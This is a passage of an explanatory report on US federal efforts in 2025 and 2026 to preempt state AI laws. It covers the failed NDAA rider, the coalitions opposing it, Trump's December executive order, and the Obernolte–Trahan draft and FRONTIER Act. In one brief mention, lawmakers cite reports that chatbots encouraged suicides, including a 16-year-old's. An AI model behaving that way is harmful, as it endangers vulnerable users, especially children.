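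In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) officially opposed the rider after a supermajority of its members voted to do so. Matsui sent her letter on November 26 with 80 Democratic colleagues, some of them well outside the party's left. At a hearing on chatbots, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said she could not reconcile Republicans' concern about the risks to children with the effort to ban state rules. "Let's just say in public what you are pushing in private," she told them, as Common Dreams reported.

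### Unions and advocacy groups

The largest joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), went to congressional leaders and the heads of the Armed Services committees on November 19. Its 255 signers include civil-rights organizations such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, child-safety groups such as ParentsTogether Action, and the AI safety groups Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Unions, arts organizations and environmental groups also signed. A few signers are small companies and local campaigns, so the total is a better measure of the coalition's breadth than of its influence.

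The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions representing nearly 15 million workers, wrote separately to House members on November 20. Its president, Elizabeth Shuler, argued that employers were using AI to cut jobs and undermine workers' rights, and that states were providing protections Congress had not. Faith leaders and whistleblowers also sent letters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

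The opponents also had wealthy backers. Americans for Responsible Innovation drew on donor networks concerned with AI safety, according to a Forbes report that Belanger cited. Forbes put the lobbying contest between the two sides at $150 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation also coordinated some of the opposition, so the letters were not all independent.

### The opponents' reasons

Some opponents defended the states' authority on principle. Hawley accepted that some states probably had "crazy" regulations but told The Washington Stand "that's why we have federalism" and said states should be able to experiment. The attorneys general argued on more practical grounds that AI changes quickly and states can respond faster than Congress. Both arguments apply even if preemption comes with good federal rules, although Congress could partly address the second by letting states add to a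 federal minimum.

Child safety was the concern that most clearly crossed party lines. The attorneys general, quoted by JURIST, warned of AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". Matsui and her colleagues cited reports that chatbots had encouraged suicides, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

Supporters replied that states would keep their powers over children and consumers. Trump, as quoted by Duball, promised a standard that "protects children AND prevents censorship", and TechNet gave similar assurances. In June, Cruz had offered one way to decide which laws states could keep. His summary of the first moratorium, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, encouraged states to adopt "tech-neutral policies", meaning laws that apply whether or not a product uses AI. An ordinary fraud statute fits that description, but a law about how chatbots may talk to children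 does not unless it also covers other technology.

The attorneys general did not think general laws were enough. They wanted "narrowly tailored" AI laws to complement the states' older statutes on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Kelley Drye. The coalition that wrote on November 19 added that, without rules requiring companies to disclose how a system works, state officials may be unable to prove that it broke a discrimination or liability law that remains in force. This argument is a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, and it also applies to TechNet's proposal to stop states from requiring audits.

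The same coalition overstated its case elsewhere when it wrote that preemption would leave a company "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public" even if the company deliberately designed a harmful algorithm. That might be true of the broadest kind of preemption, but some of the drafts under discussion were narrower, and the signatories had no published text to judge. Supporters also had no published text to back their assurances about child-safety laws.

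Opponents also objected to using the defense bill for AI preemption. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference told Quinlan that nobody could argue the measure had "anything to do with defense", and Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* called the method "highly inappropriate". The same complaint would apply to many NDAA riders that pass without much protest, but it had more force here because the proposal affected laws in every state and leaders were negotiating it in private. Matsui and her colleagues objected specifically to bypassing public debate and the usual committee process.

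### Federal-standard supporters who rejected this attempt

The lack of federal rules put off people who might otherwise have supported preemption. Moderate Democrats and members of California's delegation told Punchbowl they were interested in a federal AI law that overrode state ones, according to the report reproduced by The Tech Oversight Project. They would not accept a blanket pause without a federal standard first, nor would several conservative Republicans. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE bill and became the first election target of Leading the Future, also favored an eventual federal standard. He told CNBC the actual dispute was whether to stop the states "before the feds have solved the problem".

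Third Way, a center-left research group, stated this position most fully on November 21 in its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025). The group's technology director, Ruth Whittaker, agreed with Trump that AI development needed one federal standard and wanted Congress to "eliminate the patchwork of state laws regulating AI developers". But she wanted this done within a comprehensive safety framework that would prevent the most advanced models from causing widespread harm. She opposed adding last-minute language to the NDAA because it would remove state protections without replacing them.

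Whittaker's and O'Bagy's proposals would both have ended state regulation of frontier developers. But Whittaker made binding federal safety standards a condition of preemption, while TechNet preferred voluntary guidance and new rules only where existing law had proven gaps.

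## Why was the provision left out, and what did TechNet seek next?

House Republican leaders gave up on using the defense bill to override state AI laws on December 2, 2025, and Trump signed the bill on December 18 without such a provision. TechNet then welcomed the president's attempt to restrain the states by executive order but kept asking Congress for a statute, which Congress had still not passed a year later.

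### The provision's last days

Some of the resistance came from the lawmakers writing the bill. A key Democratic leader on the NDAA said it would be "inappropriate" to include a ban on state AI regulation, according to Punchbowl News' *Top defense Democrat opposes AI preemption in NDAA*. Bloomberg Government reported that Sacks pressed on despite resistance from members of the defense committees in both chambers. It did not name them, and neither committee immediately responded to its questions, so the evidence of Republican objections on the committees is weaker than the evidence of Democratic ones.

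Even the provision's Senate supporters were guarded about it. Cruz told Fox News that talks were continuing but that "it is the White House that is driving". Thune called the idea "controversial".

On December 2, Thune described both sides as "dug in", and Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though leaders were "still looking at other places". Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, planned to publish the negotiated bill on December 4. The House passed it on December 10 by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate passed it on December 17 by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Trump signed it on December 18.

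The final law does not preempt state AI laws. Over the following year, the main attempts to override those laws all came from the executive branch rather than legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Scalise's remark about the "best place" doesn't explain much, because leaders accepted other riders with little connection to defense. GovInfo's list of acts within the law includes the Lumbee Fairness Act, which concerns a Native American tribe in North Carolina, and the North Pacific Research Board Enhancement Act. Leaders must have had another reason to leave the preemption provision out.

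### Why the negotiators left it out

The best-documented reason is that the provision endangered the bill's majority in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 24 of the 77 votes for the final bill came from Democrats and independents. Schatz had promised that Democrats would block preemption, and Markey and Warren had asked colleagues to vote against any defense bill containing it. It is less certain that enough Democrats would have voted against the bill. It also supported a military pay increase, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025), and no count of how they planned to vote became public.

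Republican divisions made it harder to secure enough votes. Fox News reported that Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, who had helped defeat the summer's moratorium, all welcomed the news that the provision had been left out. If those three had voted against the bill, leaders would have needed ten votes from outside the party instead of seven. It is not known whether any of them would have opposed the whole NDAA over AI.

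Committee leaders may have wanted to protect their bill from an outside dispute. Wilson (2025), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, noted that the NDAA had just passed for the 65th consecutive year. Its managers had good reason to avoid a provision that could break that record. But this motive is an inference, since the reporting establishes only that some committee members resisted.

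The shortage of time is also an inference, though a reasonable one. Supporters started late, and two days after Scalise's concession it still wasn't clear what the provision would have contained, according to Neenan (2025), in *Scalise*. However, Scalise did not cite a lack of time, and the House did not vote for another eight days. Leaders with an agreement could probably have added the provision in those days, so time was short mainly because they had not settled what it would say.

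Transformer blamed the provision's omission on the lack of a meaningful federal standard. In its view, Scalise and Cruz were probably open to negotiation but had united their opponents by offering so little at the start. Lawmakers' statements give this commentary some support. Moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans had refused a blanket pause without federal rules. Hawley told Fox News that he agreed Congress should create one standard, and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. The explanation fits Johnson less well, since he did not trust Congress to write any framework.

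Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited the provision's omission to "a widespread and powerful coalition" of parents, workers, faith leaders and state lawmakers. His group had organized part of that coalition and had an interest in claiming the victory. The letters show broad opposition, but no negotiator has publicly said that the letters changed the outcome.

### The executive order of December 11

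Trump already had another plan, a draft executive order that had circulated in November. It would direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to plan how to withhold broadband money from them. That money was what remained in the federal broadband program after states had paid to build networks. Neenan put it at $21 billion across all states and territories, far more than the $500 million AI fund at issue in the summer.

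Trump signed a version of the order on December 11, nine days after Scalise's concession. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the leftover broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also ordered an evaluation to find state laws that require ideological bias or alter truthful AI outputs, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

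An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A state that loses broadband money can still enforce its AI law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order left that step to Congress and directed the administration to work with lawmakers on a single standard that would override conflicting state laws, protect children and respect copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

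TechNet supported the order. Moore called it "an important step" toward clear and consistent rules, but said the administration's efforts had to be "complemented by congressional action". Moore was right about the law, because a company cannot safely ignore a state statute just because the Justice Department opposes it.

The order's effects over the next year are hard to separate from other pressures. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court ruled on the suits, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". TechNet had lobbied for changes to the original act, so the industry got some of what it wanted from the Colorado legislature after failing to get it from Congress.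 The lawsuits may have helped, but Colorado had delayed the act over its costs well before Trump signed the order, and Polis was already a critic of state-by-state regulation.

In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would declare a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that federal law can displace a state law even if Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and courts do not have to accept it.

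### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep some powers, including over child safety, but lawmakers would have to decide which other state rules imposed "undue burdens", the question on which the 2025 attempt had failed. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

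The release came in the same week as TechNet's annual lobbying visit to Washington. Moore said that members of both parties increasingly recognized the need for a federal framework and that it was "past time" for Congress to act. She wanted a law that focused on high-risk uses and national security, had NIST develop science-based standards, and avoided a patchwork of conflicting state laws. Moore thanked the administration for its leadership but didn't endorse its text or specify which state laws Congress should override, so her statement was less precise than O'Bagy's essay the previous autumn.

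### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

The first detailed bipartisan proposal came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the legal institute LawAI. Trahan, the Democrat who joined him, had publicly criticized the 2025 attempt. The two wrote in a joint op-ed that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

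The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

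Trahan's office avoided the word "preempt" for the best-known state laws. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (by then law) and a similar Illinois measure by making their main requirements national. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, states would lose their own rules, although their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones.

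The draft covered only part of what TechNet had sought in autumn 2025:

| Issue | TechNet's position in autumn 2025 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on developing frontier models | Override them | Override them for three years and let states help enforce the federal rules |
| State laws requiring audits or impact assessments of AI in use | Stop states from requiring them | Let states keep them |
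| State laws on training data | Override rules that reduce access to public data | Override California's duty to publish data summaries |
| Federal duties for frontier developers | Prefer voluntary NIST guidance and add rules only for proven gaps | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |

The draft would have given TechNet nearly everything it asked for on state laws about developing models, though only for three years, and very little on laws about using AI. The state rules most likely to affect most of its members, on matters such as hiring and lending, would have survived. Small developers would have benefited somewhat from the end of AB 2013, which applies to companies of every size. The few frontier developers would have traded several state laws for one stricter federal law, which would have required outside audits in addition to the kind of publishing and reporting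 that SB 53 requires.

TechNet responded cautiously. Moore said the draft "should help advance the long-overdue conversation" about national rules that avoid a patchwork, and asked to take part in the discussions. She did not endorse the three-year limit or object to the mandatory audits. A vague answer suited TechNet because its members would have borne very different shares of the cost.

Other groups were blunter. Carson called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the most states could require rather than the least, and his group had already bought advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify preempting state laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*,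 Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state consumer and child-safety laws "for nothing in return". Her claim is overstated, because the draft imposed new federal duties and expressly preserved general consumer privacy laws and state laws on AI use.

Several of the same opponents rejected this proposal even though it included a substantial federal standard, which makes it less likely that preemption failed in 2025 only because it lacked one. The White House was a possible obstacle for the opposite reason, since it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that month that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise, which might still not be enough.

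Democrats also disagreed over whether to compromise with Republicans or seek sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within a week, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A panel of House Democrats was already considering which AI policies to take up if the party won a majority in November, which gave members a reason to wait.

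### From the FRONTIER Act to the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four colleagues. They also narrowed the preemption. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas where it would set federal rules for catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

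The summary gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare laws already in force. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the bill, now backs it because the narrower wording addressed its central concern, according to Trahan's office.

The bill is tougher on developers than anything TechNet had proposed. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The secretary of commerce could temporarily stop a company from developing or deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechNet nevertheless called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as part of a continuing conversation, again without endorsing it. Moore described the bill as a framework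 for evaluating national security risks and, unlike in TechNet's three earlier statements, did not mention state laws.

The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

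There is no sign of a second public campaign to put preemption in the defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's main preemption attempts did not include the bill. This evidence doesn't rule out a private attempt, or a late one like that of 2025, when Scalise confirmed his plan only after both chambers had passed their versions.

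Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Republican leaders will then no longer decide which bills reach the floor, as they did during both attempts in 2025, but Trump can still veto what Congress passes. Trahan has already moved the FRONTIER Act away from what TechNet wanted. On November 19 she published a revised outline calling for "floor preemption", which would override state laws that are weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. California could then keep stricter rules for frontier developers, and a company could still face different requirements from state to state. Someone would also have to decide when a state law counts as more protective, which may be difficult if one law requires more audits and another requires faster incident reports.
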